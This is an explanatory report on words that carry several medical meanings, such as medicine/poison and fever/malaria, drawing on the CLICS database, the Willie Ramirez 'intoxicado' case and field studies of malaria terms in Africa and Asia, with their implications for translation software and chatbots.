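# When one word covers several medical meanings: should an AI system ask or guess?

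## How one word can carry two meanings, and how that can harm a patient

Colexification is the use of one word form for two or more distinct meanings, whatever the reason. It occurs in every language, but languages differ in which meanings share a word. Some have a single word for medicine and poison, for fever and malaria, or for pain and illness, where English has two. We call such a word a merged word, and each meaning it could have in a given message a reading. Someone who types a merged word into a translation program or a chatbot supplies less information than an English speaker would. If the system picks the wrong reading, it can give dangerous medical advice.

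### Where double meanings come from

The linguist Alexandre François introduced the term colexification in 2008. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (Tjuka, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to cover polysemy, homophony and underspecification.

Polysemy arises when a word's meaning spreads over time. German *böse* means both "angry" and "evil", and the two senses are clearly related. Homophony arises when sound change makes two unrelated words sound the same. For example, the English *ear* on a head and the *ear* of corn began as different words. With underspecification, a word has one broad meaning that other languages divide between separate words. Vietnamese *xanh* covers both blue and green, Vietnamese *tay* covers both the arm and the hand, and Russian *noga* covers both the leg and the foot.

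Polysemy and homophony are hard to tell apart in practice. Tjuka and colleagues point out that the difference is historical, and for many languages nobody knows the history well. Speakers do not rely on it either, though they have some sense of which meanings are related and which merely share a sound. Using a single term for both let linguists collect the data first and debate the causes later.

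The cause of the ambiguity still matters for medical translation in two ways. First, unrelated meanings are seldom both plausible in the same sentence. An "ear" can be part of a wheat plant, but readers won't take "ear infection" to mean a crop disease. Related meanings are harder to tell apart because they come up in the same conversations about the same bodies. Second, the speaker may or may not have had a specific meaning in mind. A Russian patient with a pain in the *noga*, which can mean the leg or the foot, knows exactly where it hurts and could answer a question about it. But a Vietnamese speaker who describes a patch of skin as *xanh* may never have decided whether it was blue or green.

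Languages also differ in which meanings they merge, so a translator can't learn one list of merged pairs and apply it everywhere. French *bois* means both wood and a forest. Russian uses one word for wood and a tree, and Yaqui, an indigenous language of Mexico, uses one for a tree and a forest. English merges meanings too. Some languages have four words where English has only *sister*, depending on whether she is older or younger than her sibling and whether that sibling is a man or a woman. A doctor who uses *sister* when taking a family history in English therefore leaves out distinctions that the patient's language may make.

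### Why the direction of translation matters

Some living languages have a word that means both medicine and poison, as the Ancient Greek *pharmakon* famously did. Suppose a parent uses such a word to write that a child has drunk some. An English translation has to say either "medicine" or "poison", unless it uses a clumsy phrase that keeps both meanings. Translators call choosing among the possible words lexical selection. The parent's sentence alone doesn't settle the choice here, but "medicine" would make the message describe an ordinary dose, and "poison" would make it describe an emergency.

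Translating in the other direction, from English into ancient Greek, can erase a distinction. Translated word for word, a label that reads "This is a poison, not a medicine" becomes "This is a *pharmakon*, not a *pharmakon*." To keep the distinction, the translator must add something, such as "a *pharmakon* that kills" or "a *pharmakon* that the doctor gives you". The English is clear, so the translator doesn't have to guess what the writer meant, but does have to notice that the obvious word is not enough.

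The two errors also differ in who can catch them. A reader of the merged language who sees *pharmakon* on its own knows that the word has two meanings, and may work out the right one or ask. An English-speaking nurse who reads "medicine" in a fluent sentence cannot tell from it that "poison" was equally possible. A conversation with a chatbot can involve both risks, because the system must first work out what the question meant and then word its answer so that "stop the medicine" and "keep the poison away" do not come out as the same instruction.

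Many medical mistranslations happen because an interpreter doesn't know both languages well enough. *Language Barriers to Health Care in the United States* (Flores, 2006) describes an interpreter who told the mother of a seven-year-old girl with a middle-ear infection to put the antibiotic amoxicillin in the girl's ears, when it was meant to be taken by mouth. Better command of the two languages would have prevented that error, but even someone fluent in both could still be unable to tell from a merged word alone which meaning the speaker intended.

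### The case of Willie Ramirez

The standard example of a misread word harming a patient comes from South Florida. Gail Price-Wise, who runs the Center for Cultural Competency, has investigated it most fully. She interviewed the family, published an account on the *Health Affairs* blog in 2008, and later wrote a book. The account below follows Working Immigrants' *An intoxicating error* (2016), a blog post that draws heavily on her research.

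On 22 January 1980, eighteen-year-old Willie Ramirez ate lunch at a Wendy's. That night he had a severe headache, and an ambulance took him to hospital in a coma. He was bleeding inside the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. His mother and his girlfriend's mother thought a bad hamburger had made him ill, and the Cuban Spanish word for that is *intoxicado*. The doctors concluded that he had taken drugs. They sent him to intensive care with a diagnosis of "probable intentional drug overdose" and did not call in a neurologist. The bleeding went on for more than two days, and by the time a doctor noticed signs of neurological damage, it was too late to prevent quadriplegia.

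The case is often retold, for different purposes. Van Kempen's *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (2007) uses it to warn doctors about malpractice suits. A 2014 Michigan Public radio report, *In The Hospital, A Bad Translation Can Destroy A Life*, uses it to introduce the shortage of qualified interpreters. Jennifer DeCamp, a linguist at the research organisation MITRE, discussed it around 2017 as a problem for translation software in *When Intoxicado ≠ Intoxicated*.

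| Account | Who used the word | Who misread it | Delay | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Immigrants | His mother, to a doctor | Hospital doctors | More than two days | $71 million |
| Flores | Ramirez himself, then his girlfriend and her mother | Paramedics | More than 36 hours | $71 million |
| Van Kempen | His mother and girlfriend | Emergency department staff | Nearly three days | Over $71 million |
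| Michigan Public | "His family" | An interpreter | A couple of days | No figure |
| DeCamp | No speaker named | Emergency room personnel | No length stated | $17 million |

The central facts of the case are well established. A young man was in a coma with a bleed in his brain, and hospital staff treated him for an overdose for at least a day and a half. A form of the word *intoxicado* contributed to the mistake. The man never recovered the use of his limbs. The *Lakeland Ledger*, a newspaper, reported a settlement in November 1983, and *Making Language Access to Health Care Meaningful*, a 2010 law journal article by Decola, cites that report.

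It is less clear who said the word. The family's version deserves the most weight. In it, the mother recalls telling the doctor, in heavily accented English, that the hamburger had "intoxicated" her son and that there had been no alcohol or drugs. If her memory is right, she used the English word in its Spanish sense herself, without an interpreter, and ruled out the meaning the doctors adopted. Only the radio report mentions an interpreter. Van Kempen writes that nobody in the emergency department spoke Spanish, but Working Immigrants places a Bolivian doctor at the scene. According to the blog, the Cuban sense of the word is unknown in Bolivia, so a Spanish-speaking doctor might also have misunderstood it.

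The printed versions are not independent either. Van Kempen relies on a 1984 article by P. Harsham in the magazine *Medical Economics*, "A misinterpreted word worth $71 million". Flores relies on an earlier paper of his own, which a contributor to a translators' forum traced back to the same article. The forum thread, *$71 million for one word misinterpreted* (Whittaker, 2006), is a weak source, but its contributors had already found versions of the story that differed on whether the patient was eighteen or twenty-two. Both ages may be right, since a man of eighteen in January 1980 would have been about twenty-two when Harsham wrote.

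A passage quoted in the thread describes a "lifetime settlement of $71 million", and Working Immigrants also says the money was to pay for a lifetime of round-the-clock care. But the *Ledger*'s 1983 headline was "Quadriplegic Gets Million-Dollar Settlement". The $71 million was probably the projected total of payments over the rest of his life, not a sum the hospital paid at once. This is an inference, because none of these accounts gives the terms. DeCamp's $17 million looks like $71 million with the digits swapped. She cites Price-Wise for her figure, and a US health agency's fact sheet, *Evidence Summary*, cites the same source for $71 million.

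People disagree even about what *intoxicado* means. Helen Eby, a certified medical interpreter who told the story to Michigan Public, explained that it describes someone who has swallowed something that made them sick, whether food, a drug or anything else. On her account it is a merged word, and a drug overdose is one of its meanings. DeCamp gives "food poisoned" as the correct translation. She found translators online debating whether "nauseous" might also do, and none of them mentioned drugs or alcohol. If DeCamp is right, the word is a false friend, which looks like a foreign word but differs in meaning, and "intoxicated" was wrong. Flores translates it as "nauseated". Eby's broad definition covers most of these meanings, and usage probably varies by country and by speaker.

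One word does not explain the whole outcome. Overdose is a common diagnosis in emergency medicine, and Working Immigrants blames the misunderstanding only "in part". The family was also wrong to suspect food poisoning from the hamburger. Had the doctors understood that this was what *intoxicado* meant, they would have had one less false explanation for the coma, but they would still have had to look for the true one.

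### Where an AI system meets the problem

The problem arises most obviously in translation for a clinician who does not share the patient's language. Such translation has long been needed. Flores cites a 1996 study in which hospitals used no interpreter in 46 per cent of emergency cases involving patients with limited English. When DeCamp tried *intoxicado* on two translation programs around 2017, Google Translate gave "intoxicated" as its main translation, with "poison" among the notes, and SYSTRAN gave only "intoxicated". The notes disappeared when another program, such as Skype's translator, used Google's output. Comparing the two programs would not have exposed the error, since both gave "intoxicated" as the main translation.

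DeCamp was puzzled that both programs translated *intoxicado* as "intoxicated". They relied largely on statistics from past translations, yet on a professional translators' site she found only "food poisoned" for Spanish into English. When she widened the search to all languages, she found people translating the English "intoxicated" as *intoxicado*. Those translations may have led the programs to make the same match in reverse. Both programs predate today's language models, so her test doesn't show how a current system would do.

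A misreading can have consequences beyond treatment. In another of Flores's cases, a mother told a hospital resident that her two-year-old had hit herself in a fall from a tricycle. The resident misunderstood two of her words, took the girl's fracture for a sign of abuse and called social services. A social worker, with no interpreter present, then had the mother sign over custody of both her children.

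The same ambiguity arises when a chatbot answers people in their own language, but it is harder to notice. If a user asks how much *pharmakon* is safe near a toddler, the reply depends on whether the question is about a dose or about storage. There may be no English version for a clinician to check, and the user may get sensible advice for the other question with no reason to suspect that the system misread the word.

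Clinics can also use software to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine, and its output may be only a label or a place in a queue. "My son drank the *pharmakon*" goes to the top of the queue if the word means "poison" but can wait until morning if it means "medicine". A nurse who sees only the queue cannot tell that the software had to choose between the two meanings.

There are three main views on what an AI system should do when a word has several medical meanings. The first is that it should infer the intended meaning from the surrounding text, which usually makes it clear. The second is that it should ask the user which meaning they intend before answering, or give an answer that covers every meaning. The third is that it should leave the decision to trained people, such as interpreters with a professional duty to clarify, and to word lists agreed in advance for each language.

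## What cross-language data show about words for medicine, poison, pain and illness

How often each of these approaches would matter depends partly on how common merged medical words are. The main source of evidence is the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications (CLICS), which now covers 3,447 language varieties, meaning languages or dialects that it counts as separate entries. CLICS provides good evidence that unrelated languages use the same word for medicine and poison, or for pain and sickness. It provides much weaker evidence of how many languages do so, and very little about the names of particular diseases.

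### How CLICS finds merged words

CLICS starts from word lists that linguists have already compiled. To make a list, a linguist works through a questionnaire of meanings, such as "tree", "medicine" and "sleep", and records a language's word for each. The questionnaires differ in wording, so the CLICS team links every questionnaire item to a standard concept in a catalogue called Concepticon. If one list has the item "medicine, drug" and another has "medicine", the words recorded for both items count as words for the concept MEDICINE.

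A program then searches each variety's words for identical forms. In the Ancient Greek list it finds *pharmakon* under both MEDICINE and POISON, so it records a colexification. Nobody checks at this stage whether the two meanings are related.

The results from all the varieties form a network in which each concept is a point, and a link joins two concepts if some variety has one word for both. The team counts how many varieties have each link, and how many language families those varieties belong to. A language family is a group of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European, which includes English, Greek and Russian. The number of families matters because dozens of related languages may have inherited the same link from their common ancestor. Counting families also helps to exclude links between words that sound alike by chance. English pronounces *sun* and *son* alike, but no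 other Germanic language does, as *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025) points out.

The first version of CLICS, in 2014, had 221 varieties, and version 3 had 3,156. Many of the lists in version 3 turned out to be very short. Its editors had wanted at least 250 concepts per language, but they checked the length of the questionnaires and not the number of answers. Tjuka and colleagues found that only 1,674 of the 3,156 varieties had that many words. They built version 4, released in 2025, under new rules:

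- Each variety must have words for at least 180 concepts. This lower bar admits languages for which linguists have only a Swadesh list, a standard questionnaire of about 200 basic meanings.
- Only the 1,800 concepts that occur in the most varieties are eligible. After the short lists had gone, 1,730 of them remained.
- The team splits 85 broad concepts into narrower ones. Some questionnaires have a single line for "arm or hand", because the linguist knew that the languages in question use one word for both. Version 3 treated "arm or hand" as a concept in its own right and so missed the merger. Version 4 enters the word twice, under ARM and under HAND, and the program then finds the match.

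The splitting has a large effect. It produced 107,921 of the 1.4 million word forms in version 4.

### Medicine and poison

Version 3 of CLICS lists fourteen language varieties, from eleven families, that have one word for medicine and poison. Three are Indo-European: Ancient Greek, Old English (*lybb*) and Judeo-Tat, a language of Jewish communities in the Caucasus. Nung-Fengshan belongs to the Tai-Kadai family of southern China and Southeast Asia. The other ten are indigenous languages of South America: Aymara, Yaminahua, Colorado, Embera, Epena, Cofán, Goajiro, Itonama, Ayoreo and Sanapaná. Version 4 has fifteen links between the two meanings, according to CLICS's *Concept MEDICINE*.

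Nine of the eleven families are therefore South American. Neighbouring peoples borrow words and habits of speech from each other, so the pattern may have arisen fewer than eleven times. But Old English and Nung-Fengshan can hardly have borrowed it from Amazonian languages, so it must have arisen more than once.

Using one word for both medicine and poison is uncommon, though it is hard to say how uncommon. Fourteen out of 3,156 varieties is 0.4 per cent, which is too low because many lists lack a word for medicine, for poison or for both. All fourteen entries for medicine carry the label "medicine, drug", which is the wording of the Intercontinental Dictionary Series, a collection of long word lists. *The Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications, reproducible analysis of cross-linguistic polysemies* (Rzymski and Tresoldi, 2019) reports that the Series supplied 320 varieties to version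 3. If all fourteen come from the Series, a little over 4 per cent of its varieties merge medicine and poison. The true share would be higher if some of the 320 lack one of the words, and lower if other collections have separate words for both.

Calculating the exact share of languages that use one word for both meanings requires knowing whether each of the other varieties has separate words or just a gap in its list. Snee and List (2026), in *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection*, published a program that makes this distinction. It codes each variety as 1 if one word covers both meanings, 0 if the language has a different word for each, and −1 if either word is missing. The share is the number of ones divided by the total number of ones and zeros. They tested the program on twenty languages and twenty concepts and found six colexifications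 and many gaps, most of them because the questionnaires did not include the concept.

A language that uses one word for several medical meanings may also have a clearer word for one of them. CLICS lists a second Ancient Greek word for poison, *ios*, which also means "arrow". Someone translating a warning label could use *ios* instead of *pharmakon*, which can mean either medicine or poison. But a nurse who receives a parent's message containing *pharmakon* still has to work out which meaning the parent intended.

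Medicine shares a word with plants more often than with poison. In version 4, its most frequent partner is "tree", with 24 links, and it is also linked to "grass", "leaf" and "root". Remedies often come from plants, as do many poisons, which may be how some of these words came to mean both medicine and poison. In Goajiro, *wunuʔu* means medicine, poison and wood.

### Pain, sickness and limbs

Mergers of pain with sickness are much more common than mergers of medicine with poison, and mergers of body parts are more common still.

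| Meanings | Varieties with one word for both | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Leg and foot | 349, from 52 families | 3 |
| Arm and hand | 294, from 48 families | 3 |
| Sick and pain | 113 | 3 |
| Pain and disease | 21 | 3 |
| Sick and disease | 18 | 4 |
| Medicine and poison | 14, from 11 families | 3 |
| Sick and fever | 8 | 4 |

The figures for limbs come from Rzymski and Tresoldi, and those for pain and sickness come from CLICS's *Concept PAIN* and *Concept SICK*. They can be compared only roughly because versions 3 and 4 of CLICS use different word lists. Sick and pain have 113 links in version 3 and 79 in version 4, but this drop doesn't show whether any language changed.

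The version 3 figures for limbs are too low because they leave out every questionnaire with a single line for "arm or hand" or "foot or leg". In version 4, the splitting rule adds 360 word forms under both arm and hand, and 1,170 under both foot and leg. A patient typing a message can't point to the place that hurts, so the system may have to ask about a limb that a doctor would simply have looked at.

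The word for pain also means "grief" in 35 varieties in version 3 and "wound" in 21. Someone who reports pain in one of those 35 varieties might be grieving, and a list of risky words that covered only physical illness would leave out this ambiguity.

### Where the counts mislead

Version 4 of CLICS has 1,023 links between "sick" and "painful", the highest count in its medical part but also one of the least reliable. "Painful or sick" is one of the 85 broad concepts that the team split, and the appendix by Tjuka and colleagues shows that the team entered 977 word forms under both meanings. If each form comes from a different language variety, the splitting accounts for about 95 per cent of the links.

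Splitting makes sense for "arm or hand", where linguists used one line because they knew the languages had one word. It is riskier when a questionnaire puts two ideas on one line, because the linguist may have written down a word for only one of them. This seems to have happened with Wintu, a language of northern California. Its source gives the word *t'aqima:s* with the note "painful", yet CLICS also lists it under "sick". Many of the 977 forms may still cover both meanings, as Indonesian *sakit* does, but the total doesn't show how many.

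Other links look like coincidence. In version 4, medicine shares a word with "war" in nine varieties and with "twenty" in eight. It is hard to see how a word for medicine would come to mean twenty. The link with war may come from borrowing. CLICS lists *dava* for both "medicine" and "quarrel" in Udi, a language of the Caucasus. Arabic has similar-sounding words for a remedy (*dawāʾ*) and a legal claim (*daʿwā*), and languages that borrowed both could easily have come to pronounce them alike. If that is the explanation, the same accident could occur in several unrelated families, and counting families would not reveal it.

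Version 4 of CLICS shows more of these oddities because its website lists every link, even those found in only one language variety. The version 3 website left out links found in fewer than three language families. Its entry for war has only "battle". In version 4, medicine has links to about a hundred concepts, about three-quarters of which occur in only one variety.

Some of the single links join different words. CLICS's *Colexifications for "POISON" and "WRONG"* pairs Thai *phít*, "poison", with *phìt*, "wrong". The two words differ in tone, which makes them as distinct in Thai as *pit* and *pet* are in English. Version 4 compares standardised phonetic transcriptions, and the team may have lost the tone when converting the source. In Yuki, another Californian language, CLICS links *mil'son*, "medicine", to *mil'onti:tam*, "elk", though the words share only their beginning.

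CLICS also has little information on specific diseases. Tjuka and colleagues' map of the version 4 network includes "fever", "disease", "cough" and "common cold", but not "malaria". A concept needs at least one link to appear on the map, so some word lists may still include malaria. But the rule that keeps only the most widespread concepts tends to exclude disease names, since a questionnaire of 200 basic meanings has little room for them. Questionnaires can omit even basic medical words. Snee and List found that one for the Western Kho-Bwa languages of north-eastern India did not include "pain". Evidence on whether people distinguish fever from malaria has to come from field studies.

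### Why languages merge some meanings and not others

Reusing words makes a language easier to learn because there are fewer of them, but reusing them without limit would make it useless because nobody could tell what anyone meant. Brochhagen and Boleda (2022), in *When do languages use the same word for different meanings?*, tested how languages balance these two pressures. They predicted that two meanings would be most likely to share a word if they were related, but not so closely that people would confuse them. Finger and toe fit this description, and Spanish uses *dedo* for both. A shared word for left and right would cause confusion, because a driver who heard it wouldn't know which way to turn.

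The study's dataset combines the usable cases of shared words from version 3 of CLICS with an equal number of randomly chosen cases in which a language uses separate words. It has 203,056 data points, covering 1,453 meanings and 1,259 languages. The study used Dutch and English words as stand-ins to measure how closely related two meanings are. The measure combines the similarity of the contexts in which the two words appear in large collections of text with how readily people think of one word when they see the other.

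Their model estimates the probability *p* that a language has one word for two given meanings:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + β₁ × resource + *s*(relatedness) + β₂ × *P* + β₃ × *G*

The logit is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which rises as *p* rises. *P* and *G* measure how often other languages merge the same two meanings, with more weight on close relatives (*P*) or on geographical neighbours (*G*). Including them keeps inherited and borrowed mergers from being mistaken for an effect of meaning. "Resource" records whether the relatedness score comes from Dutch or English. The term *s*(relatedness) tests the prediction. It can follow any smooth curve, so the model can show whether closer meanings are always more likely to share a word or only up to a point.

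The model classified 84 per cent of the cases correctly, where guessing would get 50 per cent. In the model, unrelated meanings such as "three" and "yes" very rarely share a word, and the chance of sharing rises as meanings become more related. Among the most closely related pairs, the best estimate is that the chance falls, though the data are also consistent with it levelling off. For example, Tuesday and Thursday are more closely related than calf and cattle but have a lower predicted chance of sharing a word.

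Brochhagen and Boleda then looked at opposites, which occur in the same contexts and so are especially easy to confuse. Opposites shared a word less often than a part and its whole (toe and foot) or a kind and its category (calf and cattle), but more often than unrelated meanings. Opposites still share a word in many cases. At least forty languages, for example, use one word for both "lend" and "borrow".

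A larger study in 2026, *The interaction of meaning similarity and confusability explains regularity in form-meaning mappings*, reached a similar conclusion about parts of words. Brochhagen and three colleagues published it in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers 1,995 languages from 193 families, according to *Why do both birds and planes have wings?*, a press release from Pompeu Fabra University (UPF). The researchers examined 25,138 cases in which two meanings share a whole word and 193,587 in which they share only part of one, as *grandfather* and *grandmother* do. They concluded that languages tend to reuse a whole word when the meanings belong to different contexts, like the bank of a river and the bank that holds money. They also concluded that languages tend to use different words when the meanings come up in the same contexts, and that sharing part of a word is a compromise between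 the two.

These findings suggest why it is uncommon for one word to mean both medicine and poison. People swallow both, and confusing them can kill. But the findings describe averages over many languages, so they don't show that any particular word is safe. Sick and pain share a word in over a hundred varieties of version 3, even though both come up in almost any conversation with a doctor. Languages also developed mostly through talk between people who could see each other and what they were talking about. A mother who says *pharmakon* while holding up a bottle is much easier to understand than one who writes it in a one-line text message. How often the rest of a message makes up for the missing visual context is a separate question.

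The 2026 study also points to a gap in CLICS, which links two meanings only when the same whole word covers both. A Spanish speaker can call a toe *dedo del pie*, "finger of the foot", but a hurried patient may say only *dedo*, which can mean finger or toe. Similarly, in a language that calls poison something like "bad medicine", a speaker could shorten the phrase to "medicine", yet CLICS would show no link between poison and medicine.

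### Making a list of risky words

A hospital or a software developer could use CLICS to decide which words to check in the languages it serves. The following procedure is a suggestion based on the evidence above, not an established method.

1. Choose the medical concepts that matter, such as medicine, poison, sick, pain, fever and the limbs, and collect all their links from version 4.
2. Look at the original word forms. Throw out pairs that don't match, such as the Thai words for poison and wrong. Version 4 marks the words that come from splitting a broad concept, so set those aside for a speaker to confirm.
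3. Count the families, and keep the pairs that occur in at least three. Two would be too few. CLICS has one word for blood and medicine in Daai, a Sino-Tibetan language, and another in Kísi, an Atlantic-Congo language, and both are probably accidents.
4. Check the remaining pairs for borrowed words that happen to sound alike, as may have happened with medicine and war. Records of how meanings have changed can help here. *Cross-Linguistic Dataset of Different Types of Lexical Semantic Change* (2026) classifies 234 recurring changes of meaning, with examples from 792 languages. A pair that matches one of them is less likely to be a coincidence.
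5. Weigh each pair by the harm that confusion could do. Ask whether both readings could make sense in the same message, whether they would lead to different actions, and how bad the wrong action would be.
6. Take the resulting pairs to speakers of each language the service handles. Ask whether their language has one word for both meanings, and whether it also has a clearer word.

The table below applies steps three to five to six pairs.

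| Pair | Families | If the system picks the wrong reading | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and poison | 11 | A poisoning may look like an ordinary dose | High |
| Medicine and ointment | To be counted (6 varieties) | A patient may swallow something meant for the skin | High, if the link holds up |
| Sick and pain | At least 3 | A doctor may overlook a pain in a particular place | Medium |
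| Leg and foot | 52 | A doctor may ask about or examine the wrong part | Medium |
| Medicine and wood | 3 | Both readings seldom make sense in one message | Low |
| Medicine and blood | 2 | No need to assess unless a speaker confirms it | Dropped |

Ranking the pairs by harm gives a very different order from ranking them by frequency. Leg and foot share a word in nearly five times as many language families as medicine and poison do, but a mistake about them is usually easier to notice and correct. The harm scores are judgments, and a poison centre would probably score some pairs differently from a physiotherapy clinic.

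The family count is useful for finding patterns worth asking about in many languages, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a word is safe in one of them, because a merger found in only one language is just as dangerous to its speakers. In Version 4, for example, only one variety uses the same word for medicine and fever. The three-family rule would remove that pair from a general list, but a clinic that treats speakers of that variety should still ask them about it.

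Any such list will also go out of date. *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* summarises research on European languages, which found that words change their meanings faster than languages replace the words. CLICS may not keep up with those changes, since Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) write in *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application* that they won't update the database's website further in its current form. Whoever maintains a list of risky words will have to check it with speakers from time to time, especially for languages whose word lists are decades old.

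## Words that cover several illnesses

The evidence on disease names comes from interviews with patients, parents and healers. Most of it concerns malaria in Africa, where health programmes need to know how people will understand a leaflet or a nurse's question. In Malawi, *malungo* is a merged word that can mean malaria or any fever. In parts of Tanzania, people have separate names for several illnesses that a doctor would call malaria, so in this case the English word is the merged one.

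### Homa, malaria and degedege in Tanzania

*Care-seeking patterns for fatal malaria in Tanzania* (de Savigny, Mayombana and colleagues, 2004) describes a study, carried out between 1998 and 2001, of how 80 households in Rufiji dealt with childhood illness. Rufiji is a rural district near the coast of Tanzania where malaria spreads all year round. People there distinguished three illnesses. *Homa* is a fever with vomiting, chills and a limp body, and they did not think it could kill. *Malaria* is a high fever with similar symptoms, which some parents considered dangerous. *Degedege* is a high fever with a stiff body, twitching and rolling eyes, and people considered it life-threatening. From these symptoms a doctor would suspect cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, though other fevers also give young children convulsions.

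People did not clearly distinguish *homa* from *malaria*, because they had learned the second word from clinics. One mother thought her child had ordinary *homa* until a hospital tested the child's blood and told her it was malaria. For her, the difference between the words depended partly on a laboratory result. A parent who types *homa* into a chatbot may therefore have a child with malaria who hasn't been tested yet.

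People's treatment plans also differed by the name of the illness. People said they would treat *homa* or *malaria* with medicine from a shop or clinic, at least at first. Many blamed *degedege* on evil spirits or a change in the wind, and said they would take a convulsing child to a traditional healer. One woman was waiting at a dispensary for her child's second injection of chloroquine, a malaria drug, when the child began to convulse. She left at once to find a healer because she believed an injection could kill a child with *degedege*. But another mother, whose child also had *degedege*, went straight to a mission hospital because she thought healers were unreliable.

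The same words cover different illnesses in other districts. Warsame, Kimbute and colleagues (2007) found in *Recognition, Perceptions and Treatment Practices for Severe Malaria in Rural Tanzania* that people in Mtwara, in the far south, used *homa* and *malaria* interchangeably. Several groups of lay people also gave *kigongo* and *chidumba*, words in the local language, Makonde, as equivalents of malaria. But the healers and clinic staff who mentioned these words said they meant separate illnesses, *kigongo* being a severe fever and *chidumba* a cold or flu. If a developer asked only the clinic staff, the system would translate *chidumba* as "a cold" even when a mother used it to mean malaria.

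Health education can also change which illnesses a word covers. Hetzel, Obrist and colleagues (2008), in *Obstacles to prompt and effective malaria treatment lead to low community-coverage*, surveyed two inland districts, Kilombero and Ulanga, after an intensive campaign about malaria. Of 109 young children who had recently recovered from a fever, families said that 62 per cent had had *malaria*, 22 per cent *homa* and 7 per cent *degedege*. About seventy of the children had shown at least one sign that the researchers associated with convulsions, a broad list that ranged from twitching to being easily startled. Their families called 44 of these cases *malaria* and only seven *degedege*. A Swahili dictionary with one definition for each word would therefore be wrong in at least one of Rufiji, Mtwara and Kilombero.

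### Did the name decide the treatment?

People may not do what they say they would do for a sick child, so De Savigny and colleagues also looked at 320 children under five in Rufiji who had died, probably of malaria, between 1999 and 2001. They used verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks the family about the final illness and physicians use the answers to work out the likely cause of death.

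The first treatment was usually modern medicine, including malaria drugs from shops, both for children who had convulsions (78 per cent) and for those who did not (79 per cent). Traditional treatment came first for 17 per cent of the children with convulsions and 8 per cent of the others. Six per cent of families of children with convulsions sought no care, compared with 13 per cent of the other families. The groups differed more in where they went second. About 30 per cent of patients of all ages who had convulsions and saw more than one provider went to a traditional healer second, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those without convulsions who had started with modern medicine.

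These figures weaken the idea that the word *degedege* keeps children away from clinics, but they don't test it directly. The researchers sorted the deaths by whether the child had convulsions, not by what the family called the illness. The Kilombero and Ulanga survey suggests that many parents of convulsing children may have called it *malaria*. The convulsion group was also small (36 children in the paper's table, 30 in its text). Grieving relatives may also have overstated their use of clinics to an interviewer they associated with the health service.

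Hetzel and colleagues compared treatment by the name people gave the illness. In children, the share who got a malaria drug on the first or second day did not differ significantly between *malaria*, *homa* and *degedege*, though families gave herbal medicine more often for *degedege*. Only eight children in the study had *degedege*, so the study could have missed a real difference for them. Adults who said they had *malaria* took malaria drugs more often than those who said they had *homa*.

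### Sumaya and its neighbours in Burkina Faso

Around Nouna, in north-western Burkina Faso, people divide malaria's symptoms among at least four illnesses. For *Malaria in rural Burkina Faso* (2007), Beiersmann, Sanou and colleagues held eight group discussions with mothers and interviewed 17 healers, nurses and birth attendants. They then read 100 verbal autopsies of young children whose deaths physicians had attributed to malaria, and noted what each family thought had killed the child. The names below are in Dioula, the main local language.

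| Word | Literal meaning | Closest medical term | Deaths the family gave this name |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sumaya* | Coolness or humidity | Malaria without complications | 37 |
| *Kono* | Bird | Cerebral malaria | 21 |
| *Djoliban* | "The blood is finished" | Severe anaemia | 1 |
| *Dusukun yelema* | "Displaced heart" | Severe difficulty in breathing | 0 |
| Other illnesses | | | 36 |
| No answer | | | 5 |

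Families used *sumaya*, the obvious translation of "malaria", for only 37 of the 100 deaths. Beiersmann and colleagues conclude that no single local term translates "malaria" exactly. The mothers agreed that *sumaya* could lead to *kono* but considered the two different illnesses, whereas a doctor would see mild and severe forms of one disease. If a health worker asks only whether a convulsing child has *sumaya*, the mother may truthfully answer no.

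Health workers coined the word *djoliban* to explain anaemia, so it matched its medical meaning well from the start. People accordingly said that the condition was a matter for clinics and had no African remedy. Only one family in a hundred used the word, although severe anaemia is a frequent complication of malaria in young children.

### One word for fever and for malaria

In Chichewa (also called Chinyanja), the most widely spoken language of Malawi, official translations use *malungo* for malaria. For *Understanding Interpretations of and Responses to Childhood Fever in the Chikhwawa District*, Ewing, Tolhurst and colleagues (2015) held 12 group discussions in southern Malawi in 2010 and 2011 and interviewed 22 women whose children had recently had a fever. Most people knew that mosquitoes cause *malungo*, but they sometimes used *malungo* to mean fever in general, even though Chichewa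 has a separate term for that, *kutentha thupi* ("hot body").

Parents also had other explanations for a child's fever. In local belief, *mauka* and *nyankhwa* pass from a mother to her baby through breastfeeding, and *tsempho* comes from breaking sexual taboos. All three share symptoms with *malungo*, so a mother who rules out *malungo* may still be describing a child with malaria. Again, the word only partly covered cerebral malaria. Some older women knew of a *malungo* of the brain that makes children collapse and talk nonsense, but when their feverish children collapsed, one mother thought it was epilepsy and another thought it was an illness like tetanus.

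*Malungo* also has a meaning unrelated to infection. Nkolokosa (2023), in *A Chinyanja, Ciyao and Chitumbuka Conception of Malaria*, points out that it means "knees" in Yao, another Malawian language, and "joints" in Chichewa. People also use it for an illness with shivering and aching joints. A 2017 national survey of women's knowledge of malaria used the word *malungo* in its Chichewa questionnaire. Some women answered that getting soaked in the rain causes it, which the survey treated as a misconception. Nkolokosa argues that they were right about *malungo*, since someone who walks home wet does shiver.

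The argument is persuasive for rain and cold weather. It is weaker for unripe sugarcane, which some women also blamed. Nkolokosa reads that answer as a traditional warning to children against eating crops too early. Nkolokosa also suggests that language helps explain why Yao women scored lowest and Tumbuka women highest, since people in the Tumbuka-speaking north usually just say "malaria". Language may play a part, but the survey also linked high scores to schooling and to owning a radio or television. The Chikhwawa discussions also showed that *malungo* does mean malaria to many people. The narrower lesson is that anyone who translates a question using a word with two meanings will get answers to both, and may mistake some of them for ignorance.

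The same overlap exists on the border between Thailand and Myanmar. Khirikoekkong, Asarath and colleagues (2023) held interviews and group discussions there in 2019 and then surveyed 202 migrants for *Fever and health-seeking behaviour among migrants living along the Thai-Myanmar border*. The usual Karen word for fever, *Ta Nya Ghoe*, can also mean malaria, because malaria was so common there for decades. Malaria is now much rarer, and most people in the region who have a fever test negative for it, so a system that learned from older translations could report malaria far too often.

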